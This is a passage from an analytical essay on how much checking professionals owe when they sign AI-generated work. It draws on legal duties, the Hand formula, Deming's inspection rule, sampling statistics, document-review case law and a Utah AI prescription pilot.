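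The association is much less flexible about court filings. Before submitting AI output to a court, lawyers must review both the citations and the analysis and correct any errors. Its examples of errors include misleading arguments and failure to mention controlling legal authority, so the lawyer with the thirty citations has to look for controlling cases that her brief leaves out. She doesn't necessarily have to look for the best argument that nobody thought of, which falls under her general duty to represent her client competently. That duty doesn't set a fixed number of hours either.

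The contracts example also depends on testing the tool, which few lawyers can do well. A test on a small set of contracts may show that a tool is often wrong, but it can easily miss a serious error that occurs once in a few hundred contracts.

### Reasonable investigation in securities law

Securities law has dealt for decades with signers who cannot check everything. Before a US company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement describing its business and finances. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if that document contains false statements or omits material facts. The company has almost no defense, but its directors, the other signers and the underwriters who sell the securities can escape liability by proving that they took enough care.

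How much care signers need to take depends on whether an expert certified the part that was wrong. For most of the document, they must show that they made a "reasonable investigation" that gave them reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true and complete. For a part that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, they don't have to investigate and need only show that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to. The statute measures reasonableness by what a prudent person would do in managing their own property.

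*Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968) is the classic case on the heavier duty. BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, went bankrupt the year after it sold bonds to the public. The underwriters' lawyer had questioned its managers and accepted their answers without checking them against important contracts and records. The court held that underwriters must make a reasonable attempt to verify what a company tells them, since otherwise their involvement is worth little to investors. How much they must verify is a matter of degree.

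The judge explicitly considered the effort of checking when he turned to a director who was also the company's lawyer. He thought it unreasonable to require this man to audit the company, but reasonable to require him to check what he could easily verify. That is close to a rule that the duty depends on R, the hours of review. It also fits the AI cases, since a citation is about as easy to verify as anything a professional signs for. Checking an unsettled legal argument is more like auditing the company.

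The defendants in *BarChris* also argued that the whole registration statement was expert work, because lawyers had drafted it and accountants had gone over it. The judge accepted this only for the figures that the accountants had certified as auditors. Nobody had vouched for the rest as an expert, so the signers still had to investigate it.

Even a formal certification protects a signer only while nothing looks wrong. Once she has seen a red flag, or should have, she has to investigate it. The underwriters of two large WorldCom bond issues, in 2000 and 2001, relied on accounts that Arthur Andersen had audited. WorldCom had been hiding some of the fees it paid to use other companies' networks, so these costs looked unusually low relative to its revenue compared with those of AT&T and Sprint. In 2004 a federal judge refused to rule for the underwriters before trial, because a jury could find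 that this difference was a red flag.

An AI could not be an expert under section 11 as written. An expert is an accountant, engineer, appraiser or other person whose profession gives authority to what they say, and who has agreed to be named as having prepared or certified the part in question. An AI is not a person and cannot agree to anything. A company that sells an AI tool might come closer to qualifying, since audit firms are companies too, but it would have to consent in writing and accept liability to investors for its product's mistakes.

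This requirement matters because the expert's duty to investigate lets the other signers do less. An auditor whose certified figures are wrong must prove that it investigated reasonably or pay damages, so the investigation has moved to someone better able to carry it out. If a signer relied on an AI in the same way, nobody would have investigated, and investors would have one fewer person to sue.

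The idea of a red flag applies more easily to AI work. The lawyer in *Flowz* had used an AI tool from LexisNexis, which warned its customers to review any citation that came without a link to the source. A signer who sees such a citation has a specific reason to check it, even if the tool is usually right. But a signer gets no such warning when the AI leaves out an argument.

### Responsible charge in engineering

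Engineers have a stricter rule about work that others have prepared. An engineer who seals plans must have been in "responsible charge" of them. The model law for US state licensing boards defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them, without having been involved in the design, does not meet this standard.

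The difference from Rule 11 is large when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. A lawyer who spends nineteen hours checking a finished AI brief has surely made a reasonable inquiry, but an engineer who spends that long checking a finished AI design may still have no right to seal it, because she made none of the decisions. She would have done better to spend fewer hours setting the loads and assumptions and choosing between options as the design developed.

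In Case 24-02, the society's ethics board considered an engineer who gave AI-generated design documents only a cursory review. His client then noticed misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that he had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the work, though it did not object to the use of AI drafting tools as such.

Some states let an engineer take over plans that someone else has finished, under demanding conditions. Florida does not require an engineer who reuses another engineer's sealed plans to redraw them, but she must keep records showing that she has rethought and reworked the entire design process. In effect, the state accepts that before sealing work she did not direct, she must spend nearly as much effort checking it as she would have spent doing it.

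On a large building, the structural and electrical engineers each seal their own drawings. Neither has to repeat the other's calculations, because both are licensed and responsible for what they seal. An AI has no license, so an engineer can't rely on it in the same way. The engineer who seals a drawing is responsible for any part of it that an AI produced.

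## Should the duty to check shrink when checking gets dearer?

Most of the lawyers whom courts have punished over AI filings skipped checks that take minutes. Judges have therefore said little about a signer who must choose between a two-hour check and a nine-hour one. The usual way to reason about such a choice comes from negligence law, which requires a person to take a precaution if its burden is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If the same rule applies to signers, their duty shrinks as checking takes more work.

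### The Hand formula

The rule takes its name from Judge Learned Hand, who stated it for the federal appeals court in New York in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the bargee in charge of the *Anna C*, a barge moored at a Manhattan pier, went ashore at five in the afternoon. At about two the next afternoon, men from a tug adjusted the barge's lines to move another barge. The lines gave way, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

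Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks loose, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

B < PL

Hand accepted that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But the harbor was crowded, tugs moved barges in and out all day, and hasty workers were likely to be careless. The court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. It did not decide whether a bargee also had to be there at night. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

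A signer is like a bargee, whose job included noticing other people's mistakes. The court blamed the owner only for the sinking, which a bargee on board could have prevented, and not for the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him. Likewise, a check is worth only the harm it prevents by catching errors. In the symbols used for the lawyer's brief, with L measured in hours of work, a signer owes a check of R hours if R < psL.

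Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Hand gave no figures for the *Anna C*, and a few years earlier he had doubted that anyone could put numbers on the factors. The legal scholar Wright (2003) observes that even Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two judges who favored the formula, had never managed to use it to resolve the question of negligence in any case. The formula is more useful for working out which facts matter. For a signer, one of those facts is the time a check takes, which is much easier to measure than the burden of precaution for most people accused of negligence.

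### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face a similar choice when they buy parts from suppliers. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who specialized in industrial quality, gave a rule for it in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the rule compares the fraction of defective parts with k1/k2, where k1 is the cost of inspecting one part and k2 is the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. The factory should inspect every part if the fraction is above k1/k2 and none if it is below.

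In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company tested every circuit, which wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

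The rule is demanding for legal citations. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a fake citation does $5,000 of harm. Looking up a citation takes two minutes, or $10, so she must do it if more than 0.2% of citations, or one in 500, are fake. Reading a case takes twenty minutes, or $100. If citing a case that doesn't support the point does the same $5,000 of harm, she must read each case only if more than 2% of them have that problem. If both error rates were 1%, she would have to look up every citation but would not have to read every case.

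The answer is all or nothing because every part costs the same to inspect and is equally likely to be bad. If inspecting one part is worthwhile, so is inspecting the next. Deming also assumed that the factory tests each finished product before it leaves, so the factory always finds a bad part and only has to repair the product. Nobody tests a brief or a clinical note that way, so an error may be found only after it has done harm. A signer can also check a single piece of work more or less thoroughly, so a partial check is worth considering.

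### Four ways to do one job

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job takes ten hours by hand and the person doing it leaves a serious error in 2% of cases. An AI does the job in almost no time but leaves a serious error in 10% of cases. A full check of the AI's work takes nine hours and catches 90% of these errors, and a partial check takes two hours and catches 60%. We can compare the options by adding the hours of work each one takes to the expected loss from the errors that remain.

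| Option | Hours of work | Chance of a remaining error | Total if L = 100 hours | Total if L = 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 2% | 12 | 20 |
| AI, full check | 9 | 1% | 10 | 14 |
| AI, partial check | 2 | 4% | 6 | 22 |
| AI, no check | 0 | 10% | 10 | 50 |

The partial check is the best option when an error does 100 hours' worth of harm, and the full check is best at 500. The first two hours of checking lower the chance of an error by six percentage points, but the next seven lower it by only three more. The signer should therefore apply Hand's test to the extra seven hours separately. They prevent an expected loss of three hours at L = 100 and fifteen at L = 500, so she owes them only in the second case. The full check becomes worthwhile at a loss of about 233 hours.

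If the full check took five hours instead of nine, it would be worthwhile when an error could lose as little as 100 hours. For a job with 150 hours at stake, the signer would have a duty to do the full check if it took five hours, but only a partial check if it took nine. The duty therefore shrinks when checking takes longer, even though errors are just as likely and just as harmful.

The table leaves out the time needed to fix errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. In this example, redoing the task would add an average of 0.6 hours to the partial check and 0.9 to the full one. The best option would stay the same in both columns, and the full check would become worthwhile at about 243 hours.

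Measurements of this trade-off are scarce, but Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates one from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Management consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 would handle it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. In most work that a client pays for, it takes far longer than that.

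### More errors get through

A duty that shrinks with cost lets more errors reach the people who rely on the signature. Lijo works out how many, using a standard result from search theory. The model assumes that the chance of not yet having found an error falls exponentially as the checker keeps looking. A sensible checker stops when another minute of looking would save less than a minute of expected loss. At that point, the chance that an error remains is

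average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an error that escapes − cost of fixing it now)

If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, the formula gives a chance of about 0.85%. If finding an error takes ten minutes instead, the chance doubles to 1.7%. The formula doesn't include how often the AI is wrong. As long as the AI's error rate is above the formula's result, easier checking makes the signed work more reliable, but a better AI only makes checking quicker.

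The formula assumes a search that could go on forever, but many real checks are finite. Lijo also had an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs that another AI had drafted, some with one planted error. Each brief contained nine figures, and nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. Under the reviewer's instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

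When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, and switched between the two close to the 4.5% mark. In effect it followed Deming's rule of checking everything or nothing, but a partial check was the best policy near that mark. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, because the reviewer tended to pick suspicious figures. At a 5% error rate, one lookup would have saved about four minutes a brief compared with either none or all nine. The gain is small, but it shows that Deming's rule can be wrong even for a simple task.

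### Doing the job by hand limits the excuse

A signer could go much further and argue that she owes no check at all because a proper one would take too long. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, describes a hospital that uses AI to find tumors from patterns that people cannot see. No doctor can verify the result by looking, so the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity", and some would conclude that failing to check is never negligent.

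This does not follow when the signer could have done the work herself. If a full check of the ten-hour job took forty hours, she could avoid the AI's errors by doing the job by hand in ten. The burden she can plead is therefore limited to about the time the job takes by hand. A check may reasonably take a little longer than that if it leaves fewer errors. In the example, the full check leaves a 1% chance of error, compared with 2% by hand. At L = 500, that difference is worth five hours, so the check would be the better choice up to fifteen hours.

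The limit also stops the duty from shrinking indefinitely. If the full check took impossibly long, the partial check would be better than doing the job by hand when less than 400 hours were at stake, but worse when more were. For high-stakes work, then, a check that takes too long is a reason not to use the AI, rather than an excuse to sign its work after a light look.

Doing the job by hand is not always a safe fallback, though. Frank and Costa (2026), in *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape*, describe a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. According to the statement, a professional can also be negligent by failing to use AI. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* suggests this will probably matter once a tool is reliable, widely adopted and clearly better than manual work. In the example,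 doing the job by hand leaves twice as many errors as a fully checked AI version. Htin's tumor tool may have no manual equivalent. The hospital's realistic precautions, which have a finite cost, are to test the tool before relying on it and to choose tools that flag uncertain results.

### The signer chose the tool

The most direct objection to a duty that shrinks as checking takes more work is that the signer created that work herself. She chose a tool that saved her from writing the brief, and now wants the difficulty of checking its output to count in her favor. Worse, she could reduce her duty further by choosing a tool whose output is harder to check.

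The invented example shows that this danger is real. With 300 hours at stake and a nine-hour full check, the signer owes the full check. If she switches to a tool whose output takes twelve hours to check fully, she owes only the two-hour partial check. She saves seven hours, and the expected loss to everyone else rises from three hours to twelve. A court that looked only at what was reasonable once she had the draft would reward her for choosing the worse tool.

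The formula can handle this if the court starts earlier and counts the choice of tool as one of her precautions. The first tool with a full check comes to twelve hours in total, and the second with a partial check comes to fourteen, so choosing the second was itself unreasonable. Courts already do something similar with deadlines when they refuse to excuse a lawyer who caused her own shortage of time. British lawyers expect the same approach to AI. Legal Futures says the evidence in a negligence claim will cover what the tool was, what the professional used it for and which checks she did. The Taskforce lists poor understanding of the tool and a lack of testing among the signs of negligent use.

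Looking back to the signer's decision to use the AI doesn't always count against her. With 100 hours at stake, the AI and a partial check save eight hours compared with doing the job by hand, and add only two hours of expected loss. Choosing the AI was reasonable, so she can fairly cite the time a full check takes as a reason for not doing one, but she still owes the partial check. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* discusses *Elden v. HMRC*, a 2026 British tax case in which AI-written case summaries contained errors. The tribunal required extra verification and said that using AI is no excuse for failing to check.

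The developer of the tool may also be able to reduce errors more cheaply than any signer. Htin applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A developer who makes an AI's output easier to check does so once, and every user benefits. This is a good reason to give developers a duty of their own, but it does little to justify relaxing the signer's duty, because only the signer sees the particular brief.

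### Other people bear the loss

The signer does the checking, but a client, patient or investor usually suffers most of the harm from a missed error. If 500 hours are at stake and the signer would bear only a fifth of the loss, she faces the trade-off in the L = 100 column, and she would choose the partial check even though the full check is better overall.

The formula covers harm to third parties because L includes everyone's losses. Hand developed it from cases about barges that broke loose and damaged other people's vessels. The difficulty is making signers act on the full L. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a person who can pay to check an AI's recommendation before taking a risky action. If that person is liable for harm to third parties, they have the right incentives both to use the AI and to check it. Making the developer liable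 distorts those incentives but gives the developer a reason to improve the AI's accuracy. The economists conclude that the user should be liable only when getting the user to check is critical.

Some of the work that falls on other people is easy to leave out of L. *AI Debt* (2026) describes how poorly verified AI work shifts effort onto judges, teachers, colleagues and clients, who have to check, correct or reject it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a scientific author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If five readers each spend two hours on checks that a reliable signature would have made unnecessary, they lose ten hours even when the work is correct. Those hours don't depend on p, so they need a separate term in the calculation. In the example, they would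 justify the extra seven hours of a full check whatever the stakes.

The objection also has a moral version, which is that even if L includes every loss, an hour of the signer's time counts the same as an hour's worth of harm to a patient who never agreed to the risk. British safety law deals with this by weighting the comparison. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes it, the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble". An employer can refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

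HSE, Britain's health and safety regulator, has no formula for when a disproportion between cost and benefit is gross. But some of its inspectors start from rules of thumb that allow the cost to be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, and twice the benefit for low risks to the public or ten times for high ones. A factor of three would change the answer in the example. At L = 100, the extra seven hours of checking prevent an expected loss of three hours. Tripled, that loss counts as nine hours, which is more than seven, so the signer has a duty to do the full check. The duty still shrinks as checking takes longer, but it starts from a much higher level.

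The weighting is controversial even in safety law. SHP, a health and safety magazine, reports that Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment in the later case of *Baker*, called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's words. The factors were also developed for risks to life and health, and they would be harder to defend for a commercial contract between two companies. A court could add any such weight to Hand's formula, but it would have to get its size from elsewhere.

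### Nobody knows p for a new model

All of these calculations need a value for p, the chance of a serious error. The signer doesn't have one if the model came out last month and nobody has tested it on this kind of work. She also has a reason to guess low, since a low p means less checking.

A rough estimate of p is sometimes enough to use the formula. HSE tells employers who lack good figures to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. If the catch rates in the example stay the same, the partial check is the best option at L = 100 for any p between about 3% and 23%. At L = 500, the full check is best between about 5% and 22%, and above that doing the job by hand is best. If the signer thinks 2% and 30% are equally likely, she can use the average of 16%, because expected loss rises in proportion to p.

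A confident mistake about p does more damage. In another part of Lijo's experiment, the AI drafts contained an error 30% of the time, but the reviewer was told the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. None survived when the reviewer knew the true rate. By the time values the experiment assigned to checking and errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

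In Lijo's theoretical model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a signer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task in total. One who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven. A signer who is unsure how reliable the AI is should therefore check more than her best guess suggests.

She should also need evidence before she stops checking. Deming's rule allows a factory to skip inspection only if the supplier's process is stable, and the factory has to keep inspecting enough parts to know that it is. A new version of a model is more like a new supplier. Lijo calculates that the number of error-free checks needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below some threshold is about three divided by that threshold. For the 0.2% threshold on citations, that is about 1,500 correct citations in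 a row. Few lawyers will have that record for a model that is a month old, so under the formula they should keep looking up every citation for now.

### Duties that have no price

Some duties don't depend on what it costs to comply. A lawyer's duty of candor forbids her to knowingly mislead a court, even if the lie would do little harm and the truth would be expensive. The duty limits what she can say, but it doesn't set how many hours she must spend checking, since a lawyer who hasn't checked a citation doesn't know that it is false. In Florida, her signature now states that the authorities in the brief exist and are accurately cited. Even if Hand's formula showed that looking them up was not worth the cost, that would not be grounds for stating that she knows they are real.

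An older version of the UK accounting regulator FRC's standard on the aims of an audit accepts that audits must finish in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Auditors can't pursue every matter exhaustively, so they can concentrate on the areas where errors are most likely. Finding a serious misstatement later does not in itself prove that the audit was deficient. But difficulty, time or cost is "not in itself a valid basis" for omitting a procedure that has no alternative, or for settling for evidence that is less than persuasive.

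Under this standard, cost can affect how an auditor gathers evidence, but it can't reduce the evidence below what the opinion needs. HSE sets a similar minimum by saying that employers cannot use cost-benefit analysis to undermine established good practice. The formula has no such minimum, because a high enough B or a low enough L will justify omitting any check.

A signer can usually make the minimum easier to meet by vouching for less. A lawyer without time to look up thirty citations can file a brief with only the ten she has checked.

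## When can a signer check a sample instead of everything?

A sample can show how often an AI makes mistakes (p), which a signer usually doesn't know. It is much worse at showing whether one particular piece of work contains a mistake. If a lawyer checks 300 of the 20,000 contract summaries that an AI wrote for a client and finds no mistakes, she has learned a good deal about the other 19,700. But she could look up ten of the thirty citations in a brief, find no mistakes, and still know little about the other twenty.

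### The clean-sample formula

Suppose a fraction p of the summaries contain a serious error. A summary picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. If the lawyer wants confidence c of meeting at least one error, this probability must be no more than 1 − c, which gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, she has to check 59 summaries and find them all sound. For a rate below 1%, she has to check 299. Here, 95% confidence means that if the rate were 1% or more, all 299 would be sound at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what she knew about the tool beforehand.

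For a small error rate p, the answer is close to 3/p, as in Lijo's calculation. Conversely, after n checks without an error, the error rate is probably below 3/n (the "rule of three").

The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 checks would do almost as well for 200,000 summaries as for 20,000. If each summary takes half an hour to check, the lawyer works about 150 hours to check the sample, instead of 10,000 hours to check all 20,000.

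### Checkers who miss errors

The formula holds only if she recognizes every error she sees. If she catches only a fraction s of them, the chance that a random summary contains an error she notices is ps, so she has to replace p with ps.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if she catches every error | Checks needed if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
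| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,495 |

If a signer catches 60% of the errors she looks at but stops after 59 checks, she has only an 83% chance of noticing at least one error when 5% of the items are wrong. She also has no easy way to tell that she is missing errors, because a sample in which she finds none looks the same whether she checked it carefully or carelessly.

When s is zero, no sample is large enough. For example, a lawyer could look up every citation in a thousand briefs and learn nothing about the arguments missing from them.

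### A sample can't clear one brief

Suppose exactly one of the thirty citations in her brief is false. If she looks up ten at random, she has a one in three chance of finding it. She would have to look up 29 to have a 95% chance, so she might as well check them all. Even if three citations are false, she will miss all three 28% of the time if she checks only ten.

Suppose a signer knows that her AI tool invents 1% of its citations, and that the errors are independent. A brief with thirty citations then has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented citation. If she checks ten and finds they are all real, the chance drops to 18% because only twenty are left unchecked. Checking the ten doesn't make the other twenty any more likely to be real, so she can't use a sample to support the statement about citations that Florida requires.

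For the contract summaries, she may only need a claim about the error rate. At just under 1%, nearly 200 of the 20,000 summaries could contain a serious error. Checking another summary takes half an hour and has at most a 1% chance of preventing a loss, so it isn't worth doing unless an error would take more than 50 hours to fix. The client may be happy with this approach for routine leases, but it would be a poor way to handle the one contract that the whole business depends on.

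### Clustered errors and rare ones

AI errors often come in groups. The brief in *Coomer v. Lindell* had nearly thirty defective citations, while other briefs drafted with AI presumably have none. Suppose that in 5% of briefs every citation is false, and that the rest have no false citations. A supervising partner checks 60 citations, ten from each of six briefs. The formula gives her a 95% chance of finding a false one, but because she has sampled only six briefs, there is a 74% chance that all six are sound and she finds nothing. She would have had the 95% chance if she had checked one citation from each of sixty briefs.

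Most clustering is less extreme. Statisticians allow for it by dividing the sample size by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items taken from each group and ρ measures how alike those items are, from 0 to 1. With ten citations per brief and a ρ of 0.5, the partner's 60 citations count as about 11 independent ones. Sampling at random across everything the AI produced avoids the problem, but a busy reviewer is more likely to check whatever is on her desk, which probably came from the same few matters.

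Rare errors are harder to catch by sampling. If one summary in a thousand contains a disastrous mistake, a sample of 299 will include none of these mistakes nearly three-quarters of the time. The signer would then be right to conclude that the error rate is below 1%, but would be falsely reassured if each mistake cost a million dollars.

The evidence needed to stop checking therefore becomes very expensive as the stakes rise. Under Deming's rule, a signer can stop once the error rate p is below the cost of one check divided by the loss from one error. By the rule of three, the number of clean checks needed to show this is about three times the loss divided by the cost of a check, so the checks cost about three times the loss in total. With a $5,000 loss, she has to spend roughly $15,000 before she can stop, whether on 1,500 citation lookups at $10 each or 150 case readings at $100 each. With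 a $1 million loss, she has to spend about $3 million. These checks also protect the work they cover, so the money isn't all overhead, but few signers will ever build up a clean record that justifies skipping checks on high-stakes work.

The usual response is stratified sampling, in which the checker divides the work into groups and samples each one separately. If 40 of the contracts account for most of the money, the lawyer can read all 40 summaries and sample 299 of the rest. She can then be as certain about the 40 as her own reading allows, and the sample gives her a bound on the error rate for the others.

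The lawyer can also pick the items that look most likely to be wrong, as the AI reviewer did in Lijo's experiment, where a single lookup caught three times as many planted errors as a random one would have. But suspicious items are not a random sample, so the formula doesn't apply to them. If she checks the 59 oddest summaries and finds nothing, that is encouraging, but it doesn't put a bound on the error rate in the rest, because her idea of what looks odd may be wrong. A sensible plan uses a targeted check to find errors and a smaller random check to measure what the first one missed.

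### Document review in US courts

US courts have accepted a plan of this kind for more than a decade in discovery, the stage before trial when a company may have to search millions of emails for those the other side has requested. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or not, and software learns from their choices and ranks the rest.

A US court first approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with over three million emails. The plaintiffs objected that the defense lawyers could not certify under Rule 26(g) that the result would be complete. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck answered that no lawyer could honestly certify this for so many emails, whatever the search method, and that the rule does not require it. Lawyers certify completeness only for the disclosures that each side must volunteer. When they respond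 to a request for documents, they certify after a reasonable inquiry that the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable or unduly expensive for the case.

Cost is therefore part of what the signer certifies, unlike under Rule 11. But Peck did not let the company set the limit by cost alone. The company wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, at about $5 each. Peck refused to fix that number before anyone knew how many relevant emails ranked below the cutoff.

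The parties' protocol therefore ended with a random sample of 2,399 of the emails that the software had rejected, to see whether any were important. Lawyers call this an elusion test. By the rule of three, if none of the 2,399 were important, the rate among all the rejected emails would probably be below about 0.125%. Among three million rejected emails, there could still be about 3,700 important ones.

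When relevant documents are scarce, a search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of them. Suppose the software rejects 900,000 documents with an elusion rate of 1%, so 9,000 of the rejected documents are relevant. If the software found 91,000 relevant documents, it found 91% of the total, but if it found only 3,000, it found 25%. Careful lawyers therefore also estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

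In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a dispute between two mining companies, Peck said it was now "black letter law" that courts will allow the method when the party producing the documents wants to use it. Lawyers reading every document had never found all the relevant ones, and Peck warned against holding the method to a higher standard than keyword searches or review by people, since the cost of arguing about it would discourage parties from using it.

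Lawyers who use generative AI for this work have largely kept the same tests. They write instructions that describe what is relevant, try them on a small set of documents, revise them, and then run them on the whole collection. In Relativity's aiR for Review, a commercial tool, lawyers mark a random sample themselves, and the software compares their decisions with the AI's to estimate recall and elusion. The sample has to be new because the lawyers have already adjusted the instructions to fit the documents they practiced on. Changing a sentence of the instructions afterwards can alter thousands of decisions, so the lawyers then need another sample.

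This history gives only limited support to sampling a brief, because a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for each contention in it, and a judge may rely on any one of them. A document production is a large collection, and the lawyer's certification of it allows for some misses.

### What auditors ask of a sample

Financial auditors have the most detailed rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of US public companies, distinguishes two risks in its sampling standard, AS 2315. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than testing everything would. Nonsampling risk covers the other ways to go wrong, including failing to recognize an error in an item the auditor examined. A bigger sample reduces only sampling risk, as the effect of s on the formula also shows.

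An auditor has to examine an item individually if she can't justify accepting any sampling risk for it, as with an invoice so large that an error in it could distort the accounts by itself. She then samples the remaining items. Each of them must have a chance of selection, and she must choose the sample in a way that lets her expect it to be representative. The standard lets her set the sample's size by judgment instead of statistics, so an audit sample doesn't always come with a confidence level.

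The rules are strictest when the sample contains an error. Both AS 2315 and ISA 530, the international equivalent, require the auditor to project the error onto the whole group. If she tests a tenth of the invoices by value and finds one overstated by $2,000, her best estimate of the overstatement in the group is $20,000. Correcting that invoice removes only $2,000. ISA 530 also requires her to investigate the cause, and allows her to treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases and with a high degree of certainty.

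A signer who checks ten of the thirty quotations in a brief, finds one fabricated, and fixes only that one violates these standards. The error is evidence that the unchecked quotations may include fabrications too, and with only twenty left, she should check them all.

For larger collections, a signer can plan for some errors. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, she can check 93 items and accept the batch if no more than one is wrong. But she has to choose this plan at the start. If she checks 59 items, accepts the batch if all are correct, and extends the sample to 93 if she finds one error, a batch with a 5% error rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

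Auditors can use samples to test the signers as well as the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors pick some AI-assisted research projects and ask the people responsible to explain them.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which physicians check an AI's work less as it builds a track record. Nolla Health's app asks adults about their acne, scans their faces, and chooses among preapproved topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review the app's work in three stages.

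ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a physician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports that one physician approves prescriptions in the first stage, with daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

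If reviewers found no errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it would be below about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the reviewers notice every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

The pilot allows some disagreement, though. According to ABC News, the targets for moving to the next stage include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. An AI that disagreed with the physicians about five of the first 100 patients would meet the agreement target, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. An AI with a long-run disagreement rate of 8% would still have an 18% chance of meeting the target on its first 100 patients.

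A disagreement is not necessarily an error, since two competent physicians may prefer different creams. Nolla reports, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. An AI with a true rate of 96% is so close to the target that it would miss it about one time in five on 100 patients. The requirement of no serious adverse events matters more to patients, but even 500 patients without one can't rule out a serious reaction in about one patient in 200. The first two stages may also last only four and eight weeks.

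Retrospective review measures the error rate as well as advance approval does, but the patient already has the prescription when the physician finds the mistake. A week's delay in finding it probably does little harm with a mild acne cream but could do a great deal with a blood thinner.

A 10% sample is a strange way to specify the last stage, because the chance of catching an error depends on how many cases the sample contains. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, the physician has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten errors. If it issues 100 prescriptions and one is wrong, the chance of seeing that error is 10%. A fixed minimum number of reviews would protect patients better in months with few prescriptions.

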